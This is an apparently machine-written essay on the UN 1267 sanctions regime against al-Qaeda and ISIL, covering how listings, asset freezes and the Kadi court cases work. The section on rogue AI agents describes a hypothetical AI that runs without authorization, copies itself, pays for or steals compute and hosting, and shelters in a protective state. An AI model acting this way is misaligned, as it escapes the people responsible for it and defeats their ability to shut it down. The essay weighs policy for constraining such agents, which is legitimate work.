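# From sanctions on states that harbor terrorists to lists of the people and companies that supply them, and what this suggests for rogue AI agents

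## Sanctions lists, havens and rogue AI agents: the terms and the question

A sanctions list is a published register of people, companies and other bodies with which a government or an international organisation restricts dealings. One of the best known belongs to the 1267 regime, the United Nations sanctions that now cover ISIL (the Islamic State, or Da'esh), al-Qaeda and their associates. The regime is named after resolution 1267, which the UN Security Council adopted in October 1999, a year after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. It first targeted the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering al-Qaeda's leader, Usama bin Laden. Wachtel, in *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime*, traces the regime's design to a US executive order of July 1999 and says targeted sanctions against terrorists were new to the Council, which had spent decades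 dealing with conflicts between states.

Within a few years the regime had become a worldwide list of names. In September 2018 the list had 263 individuals and 82 entities, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2018), and the UN Security Council (2026) announced another addition on 30 March 2026. A committee with the same fifteen members as the Security Council (the Committee) decides which names to add to the list (listing) and which to remove (delisting). It also rules on exemptions and reviews old entries, according to a summary of its mandate by Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

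Governments have since put companies that rent servers to criminals, and services that move cryptocurrency, on their own sanctions lists. An AI system would also need servers and a way to pay if it kept running with nobody in charge of it, so a sanctions regime built against al-Qaeda may offer lessons about AI.

### How a Council decision reaches a bank

The Security Council's power over states rests on their consent. Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Chapter VII governs how the Council uses this power against threats. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or decide on measures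 that members must apply. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, up to a complete break in economic relations, transport and communications. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of domestic matters, but Article 2 makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government facing such measures cannot object that whom it shelters is its own affair.

Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. An abstention does not block it. Russia abstained in 2024 on resolution 2734, the text now in force for the 1267 regime, and the resolution still passed by 14 votes to none (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime*, 2024).

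The verbs in a Security Council resolution show whether the Council is deciding or recommending. In resolution 2734, the UN Security Council (2024) reaffirmed its decision that "all States shall" freeze the assets of the people and groups on the list. The resolution only "encourages" states to propose more names and to get company and property registries to screen their records against the list. A state that doesn't freeze the assets breaks its obligations under the UN Charter, but the steps the Council encourages are optional.

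These obligations bind states, and in most countries a Security Council resolution does not by itself oblige a private person or company to do anything. Article 48 of the UN Charter leaves member states to carry out the Council's decisions, so each state needs a law that turns "all States shall freeze" into "no person may pay". In Pakistan, a 1948 act lets the federal government make any provisions it thinks necessary to put UN measures into effect. *Message from the Foreign Minister* (2019), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents a new order meant to clarify the freezing procedure for provincial authorities, twenty years after resolution 1267. Hong Kong implemented the sanctions by regulation. One section prohibits anyone from making funds available to ISIL and al-Qaeda, and another prohibits military advice and training.

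The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, pushes states to have such laws. Its sixth recommendation, in the version its Caribbean sister body publishes as CFATF's *Recommendation 6*, asks countries to freeze the funds of two groups "without delay" and to stop others from providing them with funds. The groups are those on the UN's lists and those a country designates for itself. The second group goes back to resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) summarises that resolution as obliging every member state to freeze the funds of anyone who commits, attempts, takes part in or facilitates terrorist acts. The resolution comes with no common list. All states must act against anyone on the 1267 list,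 whereas a listing by Washington or London alone legally binds only the people and companies under that country's law. In practice, it also constrains others who are too exposed to that country to ignore it.

The system has failed most visibly at the step from resolution to national law. Every state is obliged to apply the sanctions, but they can go unenforced in a country that has no statute for doing so. Wachtel writes that smaller countries, particularly in the early years, lacked the financial intelligence and legal machinery to apply them, and that some states rejected the basis for them altogether. In 2024 the Council was still expressing "increasing concern" about poor implementation and limited reporting.

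### What the three measures forbid

Resolution 2734 imposes an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The freeze has the widest reach. Once a name is on the list, a bank must freeze any account in that name without delay. It may not let money out, and it may not lend or pay the listed party anything from another source. If national law allows, the account can still receive payments, but these are frozen too. The account holder still owns the money. The bank does not wait for a conviction, and the Council urges states to have freezing powers that rest on "reasonable grounds" and do not depend on a criminal case.

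The UN Security Council's guidance on exemptions lets a state release a listed person's money for food, rent, medicine, taxes, utility bills and lawyers' fees if it notifies the Committee and the Committee does not object within three working days. Unusual expenses need the Committee's approval.

The prohibition on making resources available applies to everyone in a state's territory and to its nationals, not just banks. The Council says it covers ransom payments, transport and lodging for a listed traveller, and trade in oil or antiquities that benefits a listed group. It also covers resources used for "Internet hosting and related services" in support of those on the list, so a company that rents a server to a listed group is subject to the same rule as a bank that transfers money to it.

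The travel ban requires border officers to refuse listed individuals entry and transit, with exceptions for the country's own nationals, for travel that a judicial process requires, and for trips that the Committee has approved individually. The arms embargo forbids suppliers to sell or transfer weapons, ammunition, military vehicles or spare parts to anyone on the list, directly or through others. It binds a state's nationals even when they are abroad, and it applies to ships and aircraft under the state's flag. Technical advice and training related to military activities also count as supply.

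Resolution 2734 makes facilitators eligible for listing, as well as fighters and their commanders. A facilitator is a person or company that supplies money, services or infrastructure to the actor that the sanctions target. Financing, facilitating, supplying arms, recruiting and "otherwise supporting" all qualify. So does supporting someone who is merely associated with ISIL or al-Qaeda, which extends the criteria at least two steps out from the group. When the Council tells states to make terrorist financing a crime, it specifies wilful conduct, with intention or knowledge, but the listing criteria contain no such words. This matters for companies with many anonymous customers, because on the text alone a supplier that did not know whom it was serving could be eligible, although the Committee would still have to choose to list it.

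### Coercing, constraining and signalling

*How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, distinguishes three aims of sanctions. Sanctions can coerce the target into changing its behaviour, and people often judge them by whether they did. They can constrain the target by making it harder and more expensive to do what it intends to do anyway. They can also signal to the target and anyone watching that a norm exists and that the sender will accept some loss to uphold it.

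Coercion is the natural aim of sanctions against a haven government, one that shelters a wanted actor on its territory or will not act against it there. Such a government can end the problem with one order, and it can lose trade, foreign assets and standing until it does. In resolution 1267, the Council told the Taliban to hand over bin Laden, the kind of narrow demand that Biersteker and van Bergeijk find targets more likely to meet. Their example is Libya, which gave up suspects in the 1990s. In a database of almost 200 cases, sanctions of all kinds succeeded about a third of the time, but close to half the time when the target's trade with the sanctioning country had exceeded a tenth of its economy. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also give reasons why a haven may hold out. Authoritarian rulers can push the losses onto their opponents, leaders who fear for their lives if they comply will gamble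 on resisting, and a government with a strong ideological or religious commitment is "almost impossible to coerce".

That last description fits al-Qaeda even better, and in such cases Biersteker and van Bergeijk recommend constraint. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo (2023) report in *Hard Targets*, a study of sanctions on organised crime, that governments do not generally expect counter-terrorism sanctions to change terrorists' minds. A former senior US official told them, "The point was to starve Al-Qaeda".

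Sanctions usually constrain a group through its facilitators, because cutting off its supplies means acting against the people who provide them. But facilitators are also targets in their own right, and may well be open to coercion. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo note that where officials do expect a change of behaviour, they expect it from financiers and similar supporters, who have something to lose. Badica, a diamond-buying house in the Central African Republic, is an example from outside terrorism. The UN listed it in August 2015 for illicit trade in natural resources and delisted it six years later, reportedly after the company had made a number of commitments. Signalling also works on facilitators, though indirectly. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write that some of the terrorist financiers on the UN's list felt no shame, because they thought their cause just, but their neighbours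 shunned them. Other suppliers can see that happen and learn from it.

So listing a facilitator usually aims to coerce the supplier in order to constrain the customer. But a customer that is cut off may move to another supplier. This is called displacement, and it can offset the whole effect of the listing.

Research on UN targeted sanctions found that they achieved coercion in 10 per cent of cases, and constraint or signalling in 27 per cent. These rates seem to favour constraint, but making life harder for a target is easier than changing its mind, and a 27 per cent success rate still means failure in nearly three cases out of four.

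### Rogue AI agents and what they need

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current AI agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result, and repeats. Normally a person or an organisation has started the agent and is responsible for it.

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps running and acting without the authorization of any person responsible for it. Some definitions are narrower. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) reserves the term "rogue AI" for systems that have escaped human control and are pursuing their own goals. Authorization is a more practical test for sanctions, because investigators can check whether anyone is responsible for an agent's actions without first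 determining its goals. The test also covers an agent that someone deliberately released and then abandoned. An agent that a criminal gang still directs is not rogue in this sense, though the company renting it a server might not be able to tell.

To keep running, a rogue agent needs compute, a means of payment, and hosting. Compute is the processors on which the model runs. The agent needs a means of payment because processors and most online services cost money. Hosting is a machine with storage and a network connection, where the agent can keep its files and from which it can reach the rest of the internet. One cloud company may sell both compute and hosting, but an agent could also get them separately, by keeping its files and tools on a cheap server and paying per request for a model that runs somewhere else.

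The research literature gives much the same list. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent that sustains itself by acquiring and spending funds, compute credits and paid services, and treats it as self-funded once its income covers the cost of running the model, storage and access to outside services. Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself and spread without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks it into earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to countermeasures. An agent could also steal some of what it needs, for instance by breaking into other people's machines, and suppliers couldn't prevent that by refusing to sell to it.

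Outside pressure is worth considering only because rogue AI agents can copy themselves. If an agent exists as a single copy on a known machine, the machine's owner can turn it off. Once copies spread, there is "no single off switch", as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts it.

Of the three UN measures, only the asset freeze obviously carries over to software, because an agent needs services that somebody sells, and the freeze already prohibits supplying listed parties with money or internet hosting. The travel ban and arms embargo fit less well, since an agent doesn't pass through border controls or need rifles.

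Suppose a rogue agent is running on machines in a country whose government protects it or declines to have it shut down. Other states could press that government to order the machines off, as the Council pressed the Taliban over bin Laden. This depends on a single government, which may have reasons to refuse. The other states could also put providers on a sanctions list if they keep the agent as a customer. Providers are the companies anywhere in the world that sell compute, payment services or hosting. For this to work, many companies would have to drop the agent, some of which will not know what they are serving, and the agent would have to fail to replace them. Would pressure on the haven government or on the providers do more to stop the agent?

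## 1999–2015: From sanctions on the Taliban government to a worldwide list of names

The Security Council first put pressure on the government that was harboring terrorists. In October 1999 it gave the Taliban a demand and a deadline, and promised to lift the sanctions once they complied. By January 2002 the Taliban had lost power, and the Council had turned the same sanctions into a list of people whom every state had to act against, wherever those people were. Most of the change happened in resolutions 1267, 1333 and 1390.

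### October 1999: a demand and a deadline

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1267 (1999)* gave the Taliban until 14 November to turn over Usama bin Laden. They could send him to any country that had indicted him, would pass him on to one that had, or would arrest him and bring him to justice, so they did not have to deliver him to the United States. If they missed the deadline, every state had to freeze Taliban funds and refuse take-off and landing to aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated.

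The flight ban affected few routes. Inter Press Service reported in 1999 that in practice it would ground the international flights of Ariana, the Taliban-run airline, and by then Ariana flew abroad only to the United Arab Emirates.

Although the demand was about bin Laden, the sanctions did not apply to him. The Council only urged states to "consider further measures" against him and his associates, so the resolution did not oblige any bank to freeze his account. The Council created the Committee to designate the Taliban's aircraft and funds, collect reports from states and decide on humanitarian exceptions, not to list people. In February 2000, the Committee approved flights for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. The Watson Institute's *Strengthening Targeted Sanctions Through Fair and Clear Procedures* (2006), a white paper that Switzerland, Germany and Sweden commissioned, includes a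 chronology that begins with this approval.

Under Resolution 1267, the Council would end the sanctions once the UN Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had turned over bin Laden. The Council also insisted that the Taliban stop sheltering and training terrorists, but it didn't make that a condition for lifting the sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999), the US representative, Nancy Soderberg, said that the choice between cooperation and confrontation was the Taliban's. China, which disliked sanctions, noted that these would end as soon as the Taliban met the requirement. Malaysia voted in favour "with a heavy heart", because the Taliban ran almost every aspect of life in the areas they held, and measures that hurt them would also hurt ordinary Afghans.

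The UN did not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. The Taliban's opponents still held the country's UN seat, and the Afghan representative spoke in favour of the sanctions. The Council therefore called the Taliban an "Afghan faction" and targeted the faction's property rather than the Afghan state. Although this was already formally a measure against a group, it put pressure on the people who governed most of Afghanistan and would work only if they gave in.

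### December 2000: the first list of associates

The Taliban did not hand him over, and fourteen months later the Council tried again with *Resolution 1333 (2000)*. The Council was less united this time, with thirteen members voting in favour and China and Malaysia abstaining out of concern for the Afghan population (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Wide New Measures Against Taliban Authorities in Afghanistan*, 2000).

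Many of the new measures applied to the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control. States had to stop weapons, military training and acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, from reaching those areas. The flight ban now covered any aircraft flying to or from them, whoever owned it, unless the Committee had approved the flight or a recognised aid organisation was operating it. The Committee had to keep lists of the landing areas there. The Arms Control Association's *UN Passes Arms Embargo Against Taliban* (2001) put the Taliban's share of the country at about 90 per cent, so these measures came close to an embargo on all of Afghanistan. States also had to close any Taliban and Ariana offices in their own territory.

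Sub-paragraph 8(c) of the resolution obliged all states to freeze the funds of bin Laden and of "individuals and entities associated with him", including those in al-Qaeda, wherever they were. It also asked the Committee to keep an updated list of them. This made bin Laden's associates targets in their own right. A businessman who held no Taliban post and had never been to Afghanistan could now lose the use of his bank account, anywhere in the world, because the Committee had linked him to bin Laden.

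Even so, the list depended on what the Taliban did. The Council set the new measures, including the freeze on associates, for twelve months and promised to end them sooner if the Taliban turned over bin Laden, stopped sheltering terrorists and closed the training camps. Under the text, if the Taliban had complied, the Council would have had to release al-Qaeda's money as well. That would be a strange result for a measure meant to cut off al-Qaeda's funds. Perhaps the drafters still saw the list mainly as another way to press the Taliban, or perhaps they had not separated the two aims.

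In July 2001, six weeks before the attacks of 11 September, the Council was still thinking in terms of a territory and its borders. It requested a monitoring mechanism that month, partly to help the states bordering Taliban-held land, according to Uppsala University's *Afghanistan*, a chronology of the sanctions resolutions. Global Policy Forum's *Targeted Sanctions* adds that there would be up to 15 monitors, based mainly in Islamabad.

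### September 2001: a duty on every state

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001 in a three-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution requires every state to freeze terrorists' money and names no group or country as its target.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* requires every state to deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, and to those who provide safe havens themselves. It also bars states from giving "active or passive" support to people involved in terrorism. Passive support can include failing to act against a wanted group, even if the government doesn't help it. In 1999 the Council had needed a finding about the Taliban's conduct before telling them to stop sheltering terrorists. After Resolution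 1373, any government that sheltered terrorists was in breach of a standing rule. The resolution sets no expiry date and no condition for ending these duties.

The Council left each state to work out whose funds to freeze. A second committee, also made up of all the Council's members, would monitor what states did, starting with reports due within 90 days. The 1267 list was an obvious place to start for a government with little intelligence of its own. New Zealand attached a copy of the list issued by the 1267 Committee on 8 March 2001 when it announced its regulations to comply with 1373, in a statement that the news site Scoop carried as *Government passes new anti-terrorism measures*. That list cited the original freeze on Taliban funds as its basis.

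### January 2002: a list without a territory

By the end of 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies had driven the Taliban from power. That left the Security Council with no government to pressure for harboring terrorists, and its flight ban now threatened to hurt the Taliban's successors. On 15 January 2002 the Council exempted Ariana, Afghanistan's airline, from the sanctions, reasoning that the Taliban no longer owned or controlled it (*UN Security Council Lifts Sanctions on Afghanistan's Airline*).

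The next day it unanimously adopted *Resolution 1390 (2002)*, which ended the 1999 flight ban and kept the freezes. States now also had to refuse entry to listed individuals and stop arms from reaching anyone on the list. Uppsala University's chronology notes that the embargo now applied to named people and entities instead of a group holding a particular territory. The Council did not renew the other measures in resolution 1333, including the wider flight ban. Their twelve-month term ended three days later, and with it the sanctions' last link to Afghan territory.

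| | 1267 (1999) | 1333 (2000) | 1390 (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the measures hit | The Taliban, through their aircraft and funds | The Taliban, plus bin Laden and his associates | Bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and anyone the Committee lists as associated with them |
| What the Council demanded | Turn over bin Laden; stop sheltering and training terrorists | The same, and close the training camps | Nothing |
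| Where they applied | To Taliban aircraft and funds in any state | Arms and flights: Taliban-held Afghanistan. Freeze: any state | To listed people and entities in any state |
| What would end them | A report that the Taliban had turned over bin Laden | Taliban compliance, or no extension after twelve months | No stated condition |

Resolution 1390 also let the Committee list associates of the Taliban, in addition to bin Laden's associates, whom it had been able to list since December 2000. Security Council Report's *January 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2006) says that this change dramatically increased the pool of potential targets.

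The Council still planned a review after twelve months. It would then "either allow these measures to continue or decide to improve them", with no option listed for lifting them, according to the full text in the Washington File's *UN Security Council Resolution on Taliban, al Qaida* (2002), published by a US State Department news service. In January 2003 the Council said it would improve the measures further within a year, and in July 2005 it set a review "with a view to their possible further strengthening".

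The sanctions in Resolution 1333 would lapse after a year unless the Council agreed to extend them, so a single permanent member could have ended them by vetoing the extension. Resolution 1390 had no expiry date. The Council could still vote to lift the sanctions, but a single permanent member could now keep them in place by vetoing that proposal.

There were good reasons for dropping the end condition. A promise to lift sanctions is useful when the target can do what the sender wants and would rather do it than remain under sanctions. In 1999 the Taliban could at least have complied. By 2002 they had no territory from which to hand anyone over, and al-Qaeda would not plausibly have agreed to anything in return for its bank accounts. The Watson Institute describes the 1267 sanctions as mainly preventive, whereas most of the UN's other targeted sanctions aimed to change behaviour. A preventive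 measure is needed for as long as the danger lasts, and the Council never said how it would decide that the danger had passed. Wachtel is still asking it to commission an independent assessment of the sanctions regime's usefulness and strategic objectives.

A clear advantage of the new design was that it did not depend on the consent of whoever sheltered the target. But the regime had no fixed end, and the people under sanctions could no longer end them by their own actions. In 1999 the Taliban could end the sanctions by handing over Osama bin Laden. After 2002 a listed financier might cut every tie with al-Qaeda and still stay on the list, because removal required the agreement of all the Committee's members or a decision by the Security Council itself.

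### How a name gets onto the list

Every listing starts with a proposal from a state, which the UN calls the designating state. In 2005 the Council told the Committee to encourage states to submit more names, with help from the Monitoring Team, a group of experts the Council had set up the year before.

The proposal has to show that the person or entity is "associated with" one of the groups under sanctions. The Committee applied these words without a definition for more than four years. Resolution 1617 first defined them in July 2005, as UN News' *Sanctions against Al-Qaida, Taliban strengthened by Security Council* reported. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1617 (2005)* already contained the broad grounds in today's criteria, from carrying out a group's activities to financing or "otherwise supporting" them. The group can be al-Qaeda, the Taliban, or any "cell, affiliate, splinter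 group or derivative" of either. Under the resolution, a company is also eligible for listing if an associate owns or controls it, or if it supports an associate. So if a charity finances a splinter group of al-Qaeda, the Committee can list the charity and also a firm that supports the charity. Some of the people whom the Watson Institute interviewed saw the definition as progress but still found the criteria too broad.

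Since resolution 1617, the designating state has had to submit a "statement of case" that describes the basis of its proposal, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1735 (2006)* asked for as much detail as possible. In practice, the amount of detail varied. The Watson Institute found that statements to the 1267 Committee tended to run to a page and a half. One proposal to list six people reportedly came with 70 pages of faxed material, including copies of arrest warrants. Another gave 74 names and a single general paragraph of justification; a member objected, and the Committee did not list them.

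In November 2006 the Committee published stricter guidelines for adding names to its list. States now had to supply specific findings, describe their evidence and attach documents where they could. Security Council Report considered this a marked improvement, although still short of what a court would require. The new standards applied essentially to new names. Many existing entries had gone onto the list without adequate evidence, and the guidelines set up no specific procedure for checking them against the new standards.

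The proposal then goes to all fifteen members of the Committee, and the name is listed unless one of them objects within a set time, often called a silence period. By early 2006 the Committee had lengthened this period from two days to five. The decision has to be unanimous, so any member can stop a listing by placing a "hold" on it. This gives the ten elected members a power they lack in the Council, where only the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

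The Watson Institute's account of how the committees worked suggests that it was often easy to get a name onto the list, even though the rules should have made it hard. Silence counted as agreement, so most of the work fell on members that had doubts. When a proposal arrived in New York, the ministries that had to check it might already have closed for the day on the other side of the world. With a two-day limit, that left a government less than a day to decide. A hold could also become an issue between two governments, and some states preferred not to quarrel with the designating state over someone they did not know. Designating states sometimes told selected members about a proposal as much as three weeks ahead, which reduced the number of holds but left the other members with only the official period. At the end of 2005 there were 22 holds in the 1267 Committee, half of them on proposed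 listings.

The person concerned has no part in the listing process. A warning would give him time to move himself and his money to another country, and Security Council Report understood that the Committee's members accepted the lack of a prior hearing for this reason, provided that people could challenge their listing afterwards. It is harder to see why the Council took so long to arrange for people to be told once the freeze was in place. In 2006 none of the UN's sanctions committees notified its targets directly, and some people had reportedly learned of their listing from unofficial sources. In Resolution 1617 the Council had asked the relevant states to inform them "to the extent possible". Resolution 1735 gave the UN Secretariat the task of notifying the diplomatic mission of the country where a newly listed person or entity was believed to be and, for individuals, the mission of their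 country of nationality. Resolution 1822, in June 2008, set a one-week limit for doing so. But the person still had to rely on a government to pass the message on.

For years the reasons for a listing were also hard to get. The Committee could use the statement of case to answer a government whose citizen was on the list, but it needed the designating state's consent to share the statement with anyone else. In Resolution 1822, the Council told the Committee to publish its reasons on its website, which it does in a short "narrative summary" for each name. That was seven and a half years after the Council first ordered a freeze on the assets of bin Laden's associates.

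The last part of the procedure covers a listed person's living costs. Neither the freeze that the Council imposed on associates in December 2000 nor the one in resolution 1390 made an exception for them. Read literally, both freezes barred anyone from giving a listed person money for rent. The Council corrected this in December 2002 with resolution 1452, which left the state concerned to determine which funds to exempt. According to Global Policy Forum, the exception covered both basic and "extraordinary" expenses, much as today's exemptions do.

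Few states used the exception. According to Monitoring Team figures reported by the Watson Institute, states had made requests for only 23 people when the list had 345 individuals. Eight states had made these requests, six of them in Europe. The low number could mean that the freeze seldom caused hardship, but it could equally mean that many states were not enforcing it, or that listed people elsewhere had no government willing to ask on their behalf.

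### How long the list became

The list grew fastest in the months after September 2001, with the United States in the lead. The US soon put some 150 individuals, organisations and financial supporters on its own terrorism list, according to The Washington Institute's *Navigating U.S. Government's Terrorist Lists*. President Bush said that some of the groups had provided al-Qaeda with fundraising, financial, communications, weapons-procurement and shipping services. In sanctions terms, these groups were facilitators, and they were among the first names the US published after the attacks. Other countries reportedly followed.

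The 1267 Committee was adding names in the same period, and its haste led to legal challenges. By 2006, most of the court cases against UN listings concerned names added in those first months.

In March 2006 the Watson Institute counted 466 names on the 1267 list: 347 individuals and 119 entities, which included companies and charities as well as armed groups. This was about half of the roughly 925 names listed by all the UN's sanctions committees. The Côte d'Ivoire list had three. Security Council Report gives a total of 487 names on the 1267 list for 6 December 2006. Growth had slowed a good deal by then. In a briefing to the UN Security Council (2006) that May, the Committee's chairman, César Mayoral, reported four new individuals since the previous briefing. These briefings were due at least every 120 days. Part of the reason for the slowdown may be that some governments were increasingly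 reluctant to propose names because of how the system treated people, as the Watson Institute found. More than 50 governments had voiced concern about due process.

By September 2018 the Taliban had a list of their own, so the count of 345 names for that month is not simply the result of the Committee removing people.

### The split of 2011 and the addition of ISIL

US forces killed bin Laden in May 2011. His death made the 1999 demand about him impossible to meet, but the sanctions no longer depended on it. On 17 June the Council extended them and divided the list in two.

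Resolution 1988 created a separate list for the Taliban. A person can be listed only if they are linked to the Taliban in a way that endangers Afghanistan's peace or stability, so the Taliban sanctions are again tied to one country. From 2012, the committee for this list also had to notify the Afghan government whenever it added a name. Resolution 1989 left the original Committee with what it called the Al-Qaida Sanctions List. The regime that still carries the number 1267 therefore no longer covers the Taliban, the only group that resolution 1267 had sanctioned.

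The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. The Council renewed the measures against listed Taliban members and associates that December, and again in 2022 and 2023, although some of those listed were now ministers. Afghanistan again had a government that other states might have wanted to press, but the UN's asset freeze still applied only to named people and the bodies associated with them.

Meanwhile, the al-Qaeda list expanded to cover ISIL, as Uppsala University's *Al-Qaida list*, a second chronology, shows. In June 2014 the Council named ISIL as one of the groups associated with al-Qaeda. In August the Council itself added individuals to the list, six according to the United Nations, in an annex to resolution 2170, without waiting for a proposal to pass through the Committee. In February 2015 it told states to report within 30 days whenever they intercepted oil moving to or from ISIL territory.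 In December 2015, in resolution 2253, it renamed the list the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions List and added ISIL to the listing criteria.

The legal change was smaller than the new title suggests. ISIL had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and the 2005 definition already covered splinter groups. But al-Qaeda had publicly disowned ISIL in early 2014, so it was becoming awkward to list ISIL's suppliers as associates of al-Qaeda. After resolution 2253, the Committee could list a financier or an oil trader for supporting ISIL alone.

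## 2001–2016: Yassin Kadi and the courts' review of listings

The Committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi to its list in the weeks after 11 September 2001. Kadi was a Saudi businessman who had helped found a charity and had money in a Bosnian bank. He also owned companies in Albania, according to the Committee. He was accused of using these to support al-Qaeda, which would make him a facilitator, and he denied it. The UN has no court in which a listed person can sue the Security Council, so he sued the European Union, which had copied his name onto its own list. The case lasted more than eleven years and produced four judgments. The last sets out what the EU must be able to prove if it freezes someone's assets based on another government's allegations.

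### Listed in five days

On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury's sanctions office named Kadi a "Specially Designated Global Terrorist". The United States asked the Committee to list him too, and the Committee did so on 17 October, according to the case history in the European Court of Justice's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013). Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, added him to the annex of a European Community (now EU) regulation. Such regulations are law in every member state as soon as they take effect, so banks across the EU had to freeze his accounts without waiting for national parliaments to act.

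Nobody showed Kadi the evidence. In December he asked the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the regulation as far as it concerned him. He argued that the EU had denied him a hearing, interfered disproportionately with his property, and left him no effective way to have a judge review the decision.

### 2005: the lower court declines to review the list

The regulation copied the Committee's list, and EU officials had no power to leave a name out. This raised the question of whether an EU court could strike out Kadi's entry without, in effect, overruling the Security Council.

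In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance dismissed the case, holding that it could not test the regulation against EU fundamental rights because that would indirectly test the Security Council's resolutions. The court started from Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other treaty. That priority extends to the Security Council's decisions, because the Charter requires members to carry them out. The EU is not a member of the UN, but most of its founding states already were when they signed their treaty in 1957, and they could not give the new organisation more freedom than they had themselves. The court concluded that the EU had to apply the resolutions.

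The judges allowed one exception, for *jus cogens*, the small body of international rules, such as the ban on torture, from which no state or UN organ may depart. A resolution that broke one of these rules would bind nobody. The judges found no such breach in Kadi's case. Only an arbitrary loss of property would break such a rule, and they did not consider the freeze arbitrary, because it was temporary, left him the owner of his money and made exceptions for food and rent. They also held that hearing him would have served no purpose, since the EU could not have changed its decision whatever he said. The evidence, they added, could stay secret if the Security Council or the Committee thought international security required it.

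The court accepted that this left Kadi with "no judicial remedy". It found this acceptable, partly because he could ask a government to take up his case with the Committee and partly because the Security Council reviewed its measures every 12 or 18 months. Neither helped him much. His lawyers had written to Saudi Arabia's representative at the UN in March 2002 and, they told the court, never received a reply. The periodic reviews covered the regime as a whole, not individual names.

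### 2008: the higher court reviews the EU's copy

Kadi appealed, as did Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organization connected with a money-transfer business. The European Court of Justice overturned the lower court's ruling in September 2008 (*ECJ Decision in Kadi*, 2008).

The court first had to decide whether the EU could sanction Kadi at all, because he was a private person and the treaty articles on economic sanctions dealt with relations with other countries. It held that the EU could impose economic sanctions on individuals as well as on states, as Tridimas (2009) notes in *Terrorism and the ECJ*. EU law therefore allowed the move from sanctioning a government to sanctioning a list of named people, and the argument was about what rights the people on the list could claim.

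The court held that EU judges must carry out "in principle the full review" of every EU measure against fundamental rights, including those that implement Security Council resolutions. It reasoned that the EU's treaties created a legal order in which no institution can escape review, and that an international agreement cannot change this. Even if the UN Charter had a place in the EU's hierarchy of laws, it would rank above ordinary regulations but below the treaties and fundamental rights.

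Several governments and the Commission replied that the Committee had its own procedure for re-examining cases, which the Security Council had recently improved. The court was not persuaded. Listed people could now send a request directly to a UN office, but they could not argue their case before the Committee, which did not have to show them its evidence or explain a refusal. Any Committee member could block a removal.

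The judges agreed that the EU need not warn or hear people before freezing their assets for the first time, because a freeze depends on surprise. They also held that the aim of fighting terrorism could justify considerable harm, even to people who bore no responsibility for the threat. But they required the EU to give the person its grounds when it acts or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he can answer them and a judge can check them. The EU had not done this for Kadi in almost seven years, so it had breached his rights to be heard and to an effective remedy. The restriction on his property was also unjustified, because he had never had a chance to put his case.

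Kadi won, but his accounts stayed frozen. The court kept the regulation in force for up to three months because he might otherwise move his money before the EU could correct its procedure. It added that the listing might still prove justified.

### The relisting and the judgment of 2010

On 21 October 2008 the Committee's chairman released a summary of the reasons for Kadi's listing, about a page long. The Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to comment. He answered with documents showing that investigators in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had decided not to continue criminal cases against him, and asked to see the evidence behind the summary. On 28 November the Commission adopted a new regulation that kept him on the list, backdated to May 2002. It took effect on 3 December, three months after the judgment. The Commission did not reply to his comments until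 8 December.

The Commission maintained that it had done everything the 2008 judgment required by giving Kadi reasons and inviting him to respond. It had no evidence to disclose, because the Committee had sent it only the summary.

Kadi sued again in the same lower court, since renamed the General Court. It annulled the new regulation in September 2010, according to its press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds* (2010). The court held that judges must examine the evidence behind the stated reasons for a listing, at least as long as the Committee's own procedure failed to offer effective judicial protection. It found that the EU had respected Kadi's rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense", because it had refused him all access to the evidence and made no real effort to rebut his own. The court also gave weight to the length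 of the freeze, which was in theory temporary but had lasted nearly ten years.

The judges were evidently uneasy about the precedent they were applying. They acknowledged that criticisms of the 2008 judgment were "not without foundation", but left it to the higher court to deal with them. Lawyers for the EU Council, in which the member states' governments sit, had a different concern. In *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), they observed that the General Court had dealt only with the EU's relations with listed people. It had not addressed what its ruling meant for the EU's relations with the Committee or with other countries, which held the evidence.

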